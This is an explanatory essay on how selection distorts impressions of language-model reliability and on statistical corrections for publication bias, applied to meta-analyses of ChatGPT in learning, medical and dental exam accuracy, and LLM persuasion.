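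The size of the group can change a conclusion. Alexander imagines hearing one terrible story of police brutality a week and assumes that fifty others go unreported for each one he hears. That makes about 2,650 cases a year, which is one for every 38 officers if there are 100,000 officers, or one for every 3,800 if there are 10 million. Few readers know the number of officers, and the fifty unreported cases are a guess about the selection function.

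Viral errors by language models have both gaps. The number of public failures is roughly

uses × error rate × share of errors that become public

and a reader usually knows none of the three. If daily use triples while the error rate halves, public failures rise by half and the model seems to be getting worse. The comparison between two models can go wrong in the same way. A model with 100 million uses a day and an error rate of 1 in 100,000 makes 1,000 serious errors, while a rival with 5 million uses and a rate of 1 in 10,000 makes 500. The model that is ten times as reliable will supply twice as many embarrassing stories.

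Incident databases collect such stories, but the number of entries cannot serve as an error rate. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, relies largely on press reports, many of them submitted by members of the public. An error is therefore unlikely to be included unless someone notices it, recognises it as the model's fault and considers it newsworthy. Wrong figures that nobody checks, or that users quietly correct, are missing. Such a catalogue is still useful for learning what sorts of failure occur, and evaluators can turn its entries into tests. A rise in entries from one year to the next may reflect wider use of AI or keener reporters.

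### Two extremes and no middle

Readers who hear mostly about a model's triumphs and disasters will think it more erratic than it is in ordinary use. Selecting for both extremes widens the spread, as in the accuracy example, and the effect can be very large when the extremes are rare. Suppose a model is used 10 million times a day and gives 100 brilliant answers, 100 serious errors and otherwise ordinary answers. If each extreme case has a 5% chance of becoming public and each ordinary one has a 1 in 10 million chance, the public hears of about five brilliant answers, five serious errors and one ordinary answer a day. The extremes make up ten of the eleven stories but only one in 50,000 uses.

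The stories also mix different kinds of variability. The Riemann hypothesis result and OpenAI's October results came from internal models unavailable to the public, sometimes using a great deal of computing. A viral blunder may come from a free chatbot that answered in two seconds. Someone who attributes both to "AI" may conclude that one system's errors vary widely between runs, when most of the contrast comes from differences between models, configurations and items.

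One reply is that language models really do perform unevenly. The title of Epoch AI's interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt suggests that AI's mathematical abilities could be "jagged for a long time", meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem no harder. The Google DeepMind results differ between types of problem by more than chance would explain (2.5% against 9%), although the Erdős problems may be harder for people too. Kelly and colleagues found that leading models still miss some elementary questions, but they had kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The news could be exaggerating a contrast that is partly real.

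Rerunning the famous cases would help to separate rare accidents from stable weaknesses. If a viral error was a 1-in-10,000 accident, the chance of seeing it again in 20 more attempts is 0.2%. If the model has a stable weakness and fails that item half the time, at least one failure in those 20 attempts is practically certain. The reruns need to use the same model version and configuration, because developers may fix an embarrassing error soon after it becomes public. A repeated failure shows that the model has a real weakness on that item, but not how many other weaknesses it has.

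Testing whether a model's reliability is truly uneven requires a random sample of ordinary tasks, each run several times and rated for how hard people find it. If the model is uneven, its success rates will differ widely between tasks that people find equally hard, and it will fail the same tasks repeatedly. If the appearance of unevenness comes mostly from selection, success rates on such tasks will be similar and the remaining errors will be scattered. Developers can best draw the sample because they have records of what people ask their models to do.

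## Statistical corrections for missing studies

An analyst using the Heckman model can see which cells of a results table are empty, but a reviewer who collects published studies usually has no list of the unpublished ones. The reviewer has to look for signs of selection in the published results, such as a tendency for small studies to report larger effects than large ones, or a shortage of results that just miss statistical significance.

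Nearly all the methods use two numbers from each study, the effect yᵢ and its standard error sᵢ. Suppose three studies measure how much a new prompting method improves a model's scores, in standard deviations. They report effects of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 with standard errors of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which correspond to roughly 1,600, 180 and 64 observations split between two groups. The plain average is 0.40. A precision-weighted average weights each study by 1/sᵢ². The weights are then 400, 44 and 16, and the average falls to 0.23. The random-effects model uses 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) instead. The usual formula gives an estimated τ of about 0.13, which makes the weights more equal and raises the average to 0.31.

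So the choice of weights matters before anyone corrects for anything. Henmi, Hattori and Friede (2020), in *A confidence interval robust to publication bias for random-effects meta-analysis*, explain that the precision-weighted average resists selection better, because small studies with disappointing results are the likeliest to go missing and small studies count for less in it. They build on an earlier method that keeps this average but widens its interval to allow for heterogeneity. With wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², the variance becomes

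V = (τ² Σwᵢ² + Σwᵢ) / (Σwᵢ)²

In the example, the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.12. This reduces the influence of selection without trying to estimate it.

### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot is a scatter plot with each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with zero at the top. If no studies are missing and true effects are unrelated to study size, the points form an upside-down funnel, with large studies clustered near the top and small ones scattered widely on both sides below. Selection for significance removes small studies with small effects, which leaves a gap in one lower corner. The three invented studies run diagonally down to the right, with nothing at the lower left.

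Funnel plots are easy to misread. Van Aert and Niemeyer (2022), in *Publication bias*, cite an experiment in which researchers correctly identified bias in only 52.5% of funnel plots. Using a different measure of precision, such as sample size, can also change the plot's shape. A contour-enhanced funnel plot helps somewhat by shading the regions where results would be statistically significant. If studies appear to be missing from a shaded region, selection for significance is unlikely to explain the gap.

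Egger's test replaces the visual judgement with a regression, again weighting each study by 1/sᵢ²:

yᵢ = a + b sᵢ + error

The test produces a slope, b, and its p-value. In the example, effects rise by exactly 0.20 for every 0.10 rise in the standard error, so b is 2. The p-value is 0.05 when calculated with the studies' own standard errors as the noise. Methodologists recommend the test only for reviews with at least ten studies, and suggest a significance threshold of 10% instead of 5% because the test often misses real asymmetry. A significant slope shows that small studies report larger effects, but it doesn't identify the cause.

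### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the funnel and invents replacements:

1. Calculate the average effect.
2. Rank the n studies by their distance from the average, ignoring direction, and let T be the sum of the ranks of those above it. Estimate the number missing as (4T − n(n + 1)) / (2n − 1), rounded.
3. Remove that many of the largest effects, recalculate the average, and repeat until the number stops changing.
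4. Restore the removed studies, add a mirror image of each on the other side of the new average, and average them all.

The example's studies lie 0.03 below, 0.17 above and 0.37 above the precision-weighted average. The two above it rank second and third by distance from the average, so T = 2 + 3 = 5, and the estimate is (20 − 12)/5 = 1.6, which rounds to two missing studies. Removing the two largest effects leaves one study, at 0.20, and repeating the calculation around that value gives two again. The mirror images of the removed studies around 0.20 are at 0.00 and −0.20, and the five studies together average 0.20.

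Trim and fill assumes that the studies with the lowest effects are missing, whatever their p-values, and that a complete funnel plot would be symmetrical. When the true effect varies between studies, the method may add studies that never existed. Van Aert and Niemeyer describe it as the most widely used correction and advise against it.

### PET-PEESE

The precision-effect test (PET) uses Egger's regression but takes the intercept a as its estimate of the effect. The intercept is the effect predicted for an infinitely large study, which would have a standard error of zero. In the example, the predicted effect falls from 0.20 at a standard error of 0.05 to 0.10 at a standard error of zero.

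The precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) replaces sᵢ with sᵢ² in the regression. When the true effect is clear, nearly all large studies are significant, so selection has little effect on them. The bias then stays close to zero for the most precise studies and grows faster as precision falls, so a curve describes it better than a straight line. PEESE gives an estimate of 0.19.

PET-PEESE combines the two. The analyst reports PET unless its intercept is significantly above zero on a one-sided test at the 10% level, in which case the analyst reports PEESE. PET's 0.10 has a standard error of 0.08 and a one-sided p-value of 0.11, so PET-PEESE reports 0.10. A standard error only slightly smaller would have tipped the test and nearly doubled the answer. The 95% interval around PET runs from −0.06 to 0.26. (These figures again use the studies' own standard errors. Ordinary regression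 software judges noise by the scatter around the line, and would find none because the invented points lie exactly on it.)

The estimate of 0.10 may be wrong, because it is extrapolated below what any study found and depends on the assumption that bias explains the whole trend. The effect may really be larger in small studies. For example, the team with 64 observations may have adapted the prompts to each task by hand, which would have been impractical with 1,600. In that case, the effect could be 0.60 with careful use and 0.20 with routine use, and 0.10 would be wrong for both. Researchers who expect a small effect may also plan a larger study, which produces the same slope even if every result is published.

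Van Aert and Niemeyer discourage using PET-PEESE with fewer than ten studies, or with studies of similar precision, because the regression then has too few data points or too little variation to be reliable. They add that large heterogeneity biases the method's estimates.

### Selection models

A selection model combines the random-effects model with an explicit selection function. Let fᵢ(y) be the normal density with mean μ and variance τ² + sᵢ², which describes the results that studies of this precision obtain. Let w be the relative probability of publication, which depends on the p-value and therefore on y/sᵢ. The weighted likelihood of the published results is

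L = Π w(yᵢ/sᵢ) fᵢ(yᵢ) / Aᵢ, with Aᵢ = ∫ w(t/sᵢ) fᵢ(t) dt

Each factor is the general selection equation applied to one study. The simplest version, the three-parameter selection model, sets w to 1 for significant results and to a constant q for the rest. If Pᵢ is the probability that study i reaches significance, then

Aᵢ = Pᵢ + q(1 − Pᵢ)

The software finds the values of μ, τ² and q that maximize L. Comparing this fit with that of a model where q is fixed at 1 tests for publication bias.

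The correction comes from the denominators. If the true effect is 0.20 in every study, the three invented studies had a 98%, 27% and 12% chance of a significant result. If journals publish only significant results, there should be about seven unpublished studies like the smallest one for each that is published. The model therefore treats the smallest study's result as likely to be too high and barely adjusts the largest study's result.

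Estimating q requires some published results on each side of the threshold. All three invented results are significant, so the best-fitting q is zero even if journals do publish some nonsignificant results. Fixing q at zero and assuming no heterogeneity gives an average of 0.20. Small reviews often have too few results on one side of the threshold to estimate q well, and some fits fail to converge.

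The model also assumes that every non-significant result has the same chance of publication. The correction can be inaccurate if a result with a p-value of 0.06 is more likely to be published than one with a p-value of 0.60, or if true effects are not normally distributed.

### P-curve

P-curve discards non-significant results. If there is no true effect, a significant p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, whereas a true effect makes p-values bunch near zero. The invented studies have p-values of 0.00006, 0.008 and 0.016, all in the lowest third of that range, which suggests some real effect. To estimate its size, the method recalculates the significant p-values under different assumed effect sizes and selects the one that makes their distribution closest to uniform.

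P-curve and the nearly identical p-uniform assume that all studies share one true effect, and they overestimate the average effect when the true effects differ. If p-hacking leaves many p-values just below 0.05, the estimate can be far too low. A later version, p-uniform*, also uses the non-significant results that the earlier methods leave out and estimates the between-study variance, τ², so it closely resembles the three-parameter model.

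### Robust Bayesian meta-analysis

These methods often disagree. In a guide to the R package RoBMA on CRAN, PET, PEESE and a selection model give three different answers for the same set of studies on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2023) introduced, fits many models and averages them instead of choosing one.

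The extended version has 36 models. Each model either includes an average effect or sets it to zero, and either includes heterogeneity or sets it to zero. Each of these four combinations is paired with nine ways of modeling publication bias: no bias, PET, PEESE and six selection functions. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* lists the six selection functions, which have steps at different p-values and treat selection as either one-sided or two-sided.

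 As *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) explains, the models that predict the data better count for more. The weight of model j is its posterior probability,

P(Mⱼ | data) = P(data | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ) / Σ P(data | Mₖ) P(Mₖ)

The analyst supplies the effects, the standard errors and prior distributions for the unknowns. The software returns weighted averages of μ and τ, along with Bayes factors, which compare how well models with and without an effect, heterogeneity or bias predict the data. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) applied the 36 models to experiments on precognition. Correcting for publication bias largely eliminated what had been overwhelming evidence for an effect.

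Averaging can also hide disagreement between models. If models that assume no effect receive 60% of the weight and the rest estimate an effect of 0.20, RoBMA reports 0.08, a value that neither group supports. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that RoBMA pulls estimates towards zero twice, through the prior on the effect and through the models that assume no effect. A RoBMA estimate near zero therefore does not show that the true average is near zero.

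### Performance under high heterogeneity

Heterogeneity makes selection harder to detect because real differences between studies widen the distribution of results, while selection narrows it. *How to Detect Publication Bias in Psychological Research* illustrates this with a test that converts p-values to z-scores and treats a variance below 1 as a sign of selection. Without selection, the variance was almost exactly 1 when there was no heterogeneity and about 2.6 when τ was 0.3, so selection would have to remove most of the variance before the test could detect it. The paper compared six detection methods in more than 2,400 simulated conditions. All six performed poorly when true effects varied, or when even a small share of studies were published regardless of their results.

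More studies do not reliably solve the problem. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* simulated reviews in which about 70% of non-significant results were missing. The table shows how often the three-parameter selection model detected that results were missing.

| Simulated conditions | 100 studies | 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp drop at the significance threshold, no false positives | 77% | 95% |
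| Gradual selection, no false positives | 37% | 67% |
| Gradual selection, 20% of significant results false positives | 12% | 21% |

The model's 95% intervals for the amount of selection contained the true value 94% of the time when τ was at most 0.2 and the model's other assumptions held. Across all conditions, they contained it only about half the time. Z-curve infers the number of missing results from the distribution of significant z-scores, and its intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. Ulrich Schimmack, who wrote the paper, helped develop z-curve, and the simulation reuses a design from z-curve's validation.

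The evidence favours selection models and RoBMA over trim-and-fill and p-curve for estimating the corrected average when heterogeneity is high. Van Aert and Niemeyer conclude that selection models perform reasonably well with ten or more studies, unless selection is so extreme that only significant results remain. Maier and colleagues report that RoBMA performs well under high heterogeneity.

Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, tried to make such comparisons fairer by running many methods on the same four collections of simulated data from earlier studies. Every method except RoBMA was nearly as likely to find a significant average effect when the true effect was zero as when it was not. P-uniform* behaved erratically when few or no non-significant results were available. Using common data gives developers less freedom to pick tests that favour their own methods,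 though Bartoš is one of RoBMA's developers.

PET-PEESE does better in some settings than its critics suggest. *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (2026) cites simulations with a true average correlation of 0.11. Averaged over conditions with and without selection, PET-PEESE overestimated this correlation by 0.006 and the random-effects model overestimated it by 0.042. Estimates in individual reviews can still have large errors even when the average bias is small.

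RoBMA depends on at least one of its models being close to the real selection process. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) found that a simplified stand-in for RoBMA did worse than the paper's own method in simulations where the chance of publication changed smoothly with the effect. The paper's method also had extra information from outside the published studies. Smooth selection is still a realistic concern for benchmark scores.

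Reviewers cannot avoid these problems by picking the method that simulations recommend for their conditions. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (2023) calls this a "Catch-22", because reviewers must correct for selection to learn how heterogeneous the true effects are, but must know how heterogeneous they are to choose the correction. An earlier analysis that selected methods based on apparent conditions found little overestimation in psychology. The 2023 paper reanalysed the same data with RoBMA and found that more than half of the meta-analyses notably overestimated the size of the effect.

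### Correcting tau-squared

Most of these methods correct only the average effect. The three-parameter model, p-uniform* and RoBMA also estimate what the between-study variance (τ²) would be without selection. PET-PEESE in its usual form does not estimate τ², and p-curve assumes it is zero. Trim-and-fill recalculates τ² after adding imputed studies, which can increase the estimate.

Van Aert and Niemeyer ran the methods on two reviews. One covered seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy for problem gambling, and the other 24 studies of whether coordinated care makes patients with depression or anxiety more satisfied. Effects are in standard deviations in the first review and logarithms of risk ratios in the second, where an effect of 0.24 means that patients given coordinated care were 27% more likely to be satisfied.

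| Method | Gambling, average | Coordinated care, average | Coordinated care, τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, no correction | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.021 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.029 |
| PET-PEESE | 0.08 | 0.16 | Not estimated |
| P-uniform | 0.22 | 0.24 | Not estimated |
| P-uniform* | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.017 |

In the second review, the two methods that correct the between-study variance (τ²) lowered it slightly, while trim-and-fill raised it by more than a third. The selection model's 95% interval for τ² ran from 0 to 0.035, so even 24 studies were too few to tell whether selection had changed the heterogeneity. In the gambling review, every method that estimates τ² gave an estimate of zero, but the corrected averages ranged from almost no effect to a moderate one.

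### How strong selection would have to be

A sensitivity analysis varies the assumed amount of selection to find when the conclusion no longer holds. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) cites a recommendation to use selection models mainly in this way, because a single corrected figure depends too heavily on idealised assumptions.

The oldest method is Rosenthal's count of how many unpublished null results would make a significant average non-significant. For the gambling review, PET estimates an effect close to zero even though the count is 75, a seemingly reassuring figure of more than ten for every published study. Rosenthal's method assumes that the hidden studies average exactly zero, although selection would tend to hide those with lower results, and it ignores study size. Van Aert and Niemeyer advise against using it.

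A better approach is to fix q in the selection model at several values and re-estimate the average for each. The table shows the results for the three invented studies, first with no heterogeneity and then with the τ of 0.13 from the random-effects model.

| Chance of publishing a non-significant result, relative to a significant one | Average if τ = 0 | Average if τ = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 0.23 | 0.31 |
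| 25% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Correcting for selection hardly changes the average effect if all the studies share one true effect, because the largest study dominates the average and would have been significant anyway. If true effects vary, even the largest study may have been published because its true effect was unusually high, and correcting for complete selection, in which only significant results are published, removes most of the average effect.

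Another method, which Henmi and colleagues attribute to Copas and Jackson, does not need a particular selection function. It assumes only that larger studies are at least as likely to appear as smaller ones, and finds the greatest possible bias if a share p of all studies reached print. With vᵢ = sᵢ² + τ², the bound is

maximum bias = ( φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p ) × Σ(1/√vᵢ) / Σ(1/vᵢ)

If the true effect is the same in every study, selection could account for the whole average of 0.23 only if about one study in 1,600 was published. If true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.13, publication of one study in ten would be enough for selection to account for the average of 0.31.

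Mathur and VanderWeele's method reweights the published studies directly. It calls a result affirmative if it is significant in the expected direction, and assumes that affirmative results are η times as likely to appear as others. Each non-affirmative study then counts η times. Suppose the affirmative studies in a review average 0.30, the others average −0.05, and the two groups have equal total weight. The corrected average is

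(0.30 − 0.05η) / (1 + η)

The corrected average is 0.125 without selection, 0.02 if η is 4, and zero if η is 6. If the non-affirmative studies had averaged +0.05 instead, no amount of this kind of selection could bring the average to zero. When every published result is affirmative, as in the three-study example, the method has no non-affirmative studies to reweight.

The reviewer still has to judge which values of η are plausible. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) uses a ratio of four as its benchmark. In political science, Briggs and colleagues put the ratio for individual results at ten or more, so a conclusion that holds at a ratio of four might not hold in that field.

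*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* proposes estimating the range from the data instead. It reanalysed 862 results on social priming, the claim that subtle cues change people's behaviour without their awareness. The three-parameter model put the average effect at 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. Z-curve's interval for the relative chance of publishing a non-significant result ran from 14% to 100%. Fixing the selection model at those two limits gave averages of 0.07 and 0.37, and estimates of τ between 0.30 and 0.38. Uncertainty about selection therefore produced a range several times as wide as the original interval, even with hundreds of results.

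## What the corrections show in reviews of language-model studies

Within language-model research, the use of these corrections is best documented for studies of students learning with ChatGPT. Those studies measure student learning rather than the model's accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about reliability. Reviews of accuracy have mostly used Egger's test and trim-and-fill, which work badly on percentages.

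### ChatGPT and learning

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. They compared students who used ChatGPT with students who did not, and reported the difference as Hedges' g. This is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, adjusted slightly for small samples. For learning performance, such as exam scores, g was 0.867. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with ChatGPT would do better than 81% of those without it. The effects on students' perception of their learning and on higher-order thinking were about half as large.

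The education researcher Ben Williamson told 404 Media that readers had accessed the paper almost 400,000 times within a month (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026). Other researchers cited it more than 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026).

Wang and Fan checked for publication bias with funnel plots and Rosenthal's count of hidden null results, and concluded that the risk was fairly small. Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* and reported that the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) give the details for learning performance, which 42 of the trials measured, in *Z-Curve Plot*. They used RoBMA, which averages many models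 of publication bias, and also applied it to other collections of studies.

| Collection | Results | Average without correction | Average with RoBMA (95% interval) | Bayes factor for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and learning performance | 42 | 0.87 | 0.38 (−0.04 to 0.94) | 3.2 |
| Comparing people with their peers to change their behaviour | 37 | 0.17 | −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.05) | 597 |
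| Replications of an experiment on how wording affects decisions | 55 | 0.44 | 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) | 0.2 |

The last collection serves as a control because its design guaranteed that every replication would be published, so there was no publication bias to correct. RoBMA left the average effect almost unchanged, which shows that the method does not shrink every effect it is applied to.

Bartoš and Schimmack also plotted the z-scores (each effect divided by its standard error) and looked for sudden jumps. A jump at 1.96 would suggest that researchers or journals had withheld results that missed statistical significance. The ChatGPT studies had no strong jump there but a moderate one at zero, with fewer negative results than expected. RoBMA estimated that about 14 studies were missing, with an interval from 0 to 58.

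The evidence of bias is only moderate. A Bayes factor of 3.2 means that the data are about three times as likely under the models with publication bias as under those without it. Bartoš and Schimmack ran the same analysis on 27 other sets of replications that also had no publication bias by design, and three of them produced similar evidence of bias, so the ChatGPT result could also be a false positive.

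"No evidence" of an effect on learning performance does not mean that ChatGPT fails to help. The Bayes factor for an effect was 2.0, so a reader who began with even odds should end at 67% in favour of some effect. The corrected average of 0.38 includes the models that assume no effect. If those models hold a third of the weight, the others must average about 0.57. Replication Index objects to this kind of shrinkage. The reanalysis does remove the support for a large, well-established benefit.

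The corrected results show that the effects vary widely. The corrected estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, was 0.75, which would put the true effect below zero in about 31% of studies. The original analysis implied a narrower spread. Wang and Fan's 95% interval for the average ran from 0.68 to 1.05, and with 42 trials it could not have been that narrow if τ had been much above 0.6. One-sided selection narrows the spread, so correcting for it should widen the spread again, but the interval for the corrected τ (0.51 to 1.17) is too broad to confirm that this happened here.

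### Errors in the review and its retraction

The paper had other problems besides publication bias, perhaps worse ones. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic (2025) reported numerous errors in how Wang and Fan had extracted data from the studies. They asked the journal to consider retraction after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan resolved nothing. According to Plagiarism Today's summary of their objections, the review included a retracted study, mislabelled several others and did not weight the studies properly. Its own forest plot, the chart that lists each study's effect, implied an average of about 0.5 instead of 0.867.

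If the studies give 0.5 before any correction for publication bias, much of the fall from 0.87 to 0.38 may come from mistakes in the original calculation rather than from missing studies.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, according to Government Technology (2026). The notice, quoted by 404 Media, cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. It does not mention publication bias or identify a particular error, and it notes that the authors did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. Springer Nature told Plagiarism Today that it acted largely because of Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's work. The retraction therefore concerns the quality of the review and does not prove that studies were missing.

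Correcting for missing studies could not have fixed the flaws in the studies that were included. *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an essay by Williamson in Code Acts in Education, describes an examination of this meta-analysis and a similar one by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues. In most of the underlying studies, the ChatGPT group and the control group did not receive comparable teaching. If the ChatGPT group also had better exercises or more help, a positive result would not show that ChatGPT caused the gain, even if every such study were published.

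### The evidence from 67 meta-analyses

A larger analysis suggests that the problem extends well beyond one paper. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues (2026) collected 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The corrected average was 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the uncorrected figure, which implies an uncorrected average of about 0.6. An effect of the corrected size would move the average student with AI from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 58th.

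The 95% interval for this average runs from 0.000 to 0.323. The lower limit is probably exactly zero because the RoBMA models that assume no effect still had at least 2.5% of the weight. So even with 1,840 results, it is unclear whether the average effect differs from zero.

The prediction interval, which estimates where the effect in a new study would fall, matters more to a school deciding whether to use such a tool. It runs from −1.521 to 1.908. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, about four in ten would be negative. Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues looked for subgroups with consistent benefits and found none. Studies from before and after 2023 gave similar results, so the arrival of ChatGPT made no visible difference to the average effect.

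Reviews with a narrower scope have found smaller effects without any correction. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found an average effect on learning of between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on which single study it left out. Egger's test was not significant (p = 0.585) and trim-and-fill added no studies. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) found an effect of 0.31 in 15 studies of mathematics learning. These figures are much closer to the corrected average of 0.196 than to the uncorrected 0.6. This gives the corrected average some support, but programming and mathematics may differ from other subjects.

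### Reviews of accuracy and persuasion

Two reviews of models' answers to exam questions measure something much closer to reliability. Dashti and colleagues pooled studies of dental questions, and Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, did the same for the exams doctors take to qualify. A third review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), compared how well models and humans persuade people. It does not measure accuracy, but it is useful here because its two bias tests disagreed.

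| Review | Studies (results) | Average | I² | Egger's test, p | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashti and colleagues | 39 | 63.7% correct | 91.5% | 0.56 | 6 |
| Nouri and colleagues | 36 (63) | 72% correct | 99% | 0.75 | Not reported |
| Hölbling and colleagues | 7 (12) | 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour | 76% | 0.018 | 0 |

In the dental review, trim-and-fill added six studies and raised the average accuracy from 63.7% to 65.4%. If selection had favoured high scores, the missing studies would have been low-scoring ones, and adding them would have lowered the average. But trim-and-fill often adds studies even when none are missing if true results vary widely, as they do here, where the review's prediction interval for accuracy runs from 30% to 92%. The six added studies are therefore weak evidence of selection in either direction, including a possible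 preference among dental journals for studies that warn readers about a model's mistakes.

Nouri and colleagues take the non-significant Egger's test as support for the absence of publication bias, but the test often misses real bias. It also depends on the review's standard errors, which may be wrong. The abstract puts I² at 99%, but the results section puts it at 99.99%, which would mean that the variance from real differences between results was about 10,000 times the sampling variance. The accuracies ranged from 43% to 90%, and no test had more than 2,700 questions. For I² to reach 99.99% with those accuracies, the typical test would have needed tens of thousands of questions. Either the figure is a misprint or the software used standard errors that were far too small, in which case the p-value of 0.75 means little.

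In the persuasion review, Egger's test showed that effects varied with their standard error, while trim-and-fill added no results. The two methods can disagree because Egger's test responds to any trend, whereas trim-and-fill detects only extreme results on one side that have no counterpart on the other. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, but 12 results from seven studies are too few to support much confidence either way. Selection might not shift the average, because a study is newsworthy whether or not it finds that machines out-argue people. Selection in both directions would mainly inflate the heterogeneity.

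Some of the evidence missing from this review can be identified. Eleven studies had a suitable design, but four did not report the statistics needed to calculate an effect, and their authors did not supply enough information when asked. If each of the four had contributed one effect of 0.3 and every effect had equal weight, the average would have risen from 0.02 to 0.09, which is still small but close to the upper end of the review's 95% interval.

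The choice of cases can also bias reviews of medical diagnosis. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (2025) found an average accuracy of 52.1% for the models, with physicians 9.9 percentage points higher (95% interval −2.3 to 22.0). *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025) covered 30 studies and rated most of them at high risk of bias, mainly because they used cases whose diagnosis was already known. Such cases may be clearer than those doctors see in practice, and published cases may have been in a model's training data. Tests for missing studies cannot detect either problem.

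### Why accuracy distorts a funnel plot

Funnel-plot methods assume that a study's standard error does not inherently depend on its result. This assumption fails for accuracy scores, whose standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 items, the standard error is 3.5 points for a score of 50% and 1.5 points for a score of 95%. High scores therefore look more precise than middling ones, even on tests of the same length.

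Suppose five studies each use 200 items and publish whatever they find. Their accuracies are 50%, 65%, 80%, 90% and 95%, because they tested different models. Nothing is missing, yet the standard tools go badly wrong:

- Egger's test finds significant asymmetry, with a p-value of about 0.015.
- PET, which extends the trend to a standard error of zero, gives a corrected accuracy of 125%.
- Trim-and-fill adds two studies, with accuracies of 117% and 132%.
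- The precision-weighted average is 85%, although the plain average is 76%.

A random-effects average would stay near 76%, because real differences between the studies dominate its weights.

The direction of the error depends on how hard the test is. When scores are above 50%, the lower scores have the larger standard errors, so the plot looks as if high-scoring studies were missing, which can hide a real preference for high scores. When scores are below 50%, as they often are on new benchmarks, the higher scores have the larger standard errors, and the plot looks as if low-scoring studies were missing. With accuracies of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, PET would correct the average to −25%.

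Analysing arcsin(√p) instead of the accuracy p removes most of the problem, because its standard error is about 1/(2√n) whatever the accuracy. On this scale all five studies have the same standard error, 0.035, so there is no trend for Egger's test to estimate. Dashti and colleagues used a refined version of this transformation for their main analysis, so the artefact probably does not explain their six added studies. Nouri and colleagues do not mention a transformation.

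Even on the better scale, asymmetry can arise without selection. The standard error on that scale depends only on the number of questions, so Egger's test compares scores on long and short question sets. In the dental review, 13 studies used official exam material, including one set of 1,461 questions. In another 21, the researchers wrote their own questions, and many of those sets had 15 to 50. If the researchers' questions are easier or harder than the official ones, accuracy will vary with the number of questions even if researchers publish every result.

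Selection models and p-curve are used to find results that just reach statistical significance, but a plain accuracy has no natural null value. A score of 64% on 100 questions is 13 standard errors above zero, so every study would count as significant if tested against zero. These methods make sense only for comparisons, such as a model against physicians or one prompt against another.

### The same models, counted many times

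The corrections also assume that the studies are independent, which is rarely true in reviews of language models. All but one of the 39 dental studies tested some version of ChatGPT. In the licensing-exam review, 53 of the 63 results came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Two results from one study usually share the same questions, so an unusually hard exam will lower both scores.

This makes the average look more certain than it is. If models differ in their true accuracy with variance σ², they contribute

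σ² × Σ qⱼ²

to the variance of the average, where qⱼ is the share of results that come from model j. Nouri and colleagues had 30 results for GPT-4, 23 for GPT-3.5, four for Bing, and three each for Claude and Gemini or Bard. The sum is 0.37, as if they had tested 2.7 models equally often. The five averages, from 60% for GPT-3.5 to 81% for GPT-4, have a standard deviation of about 8 points. The uncertainty from the choice of models alone is therefore 8 × √0.37, or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points. The published interval is 70% to 75%.

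The wider interval applies only if the review is meant to describe language models in general. For a reader interested in GPT-4, the average for that model is more useful than the overall figure of 72%, which mostly reflects how often researchers tested each model and would have been higher if fewer had used GPT-3.5.

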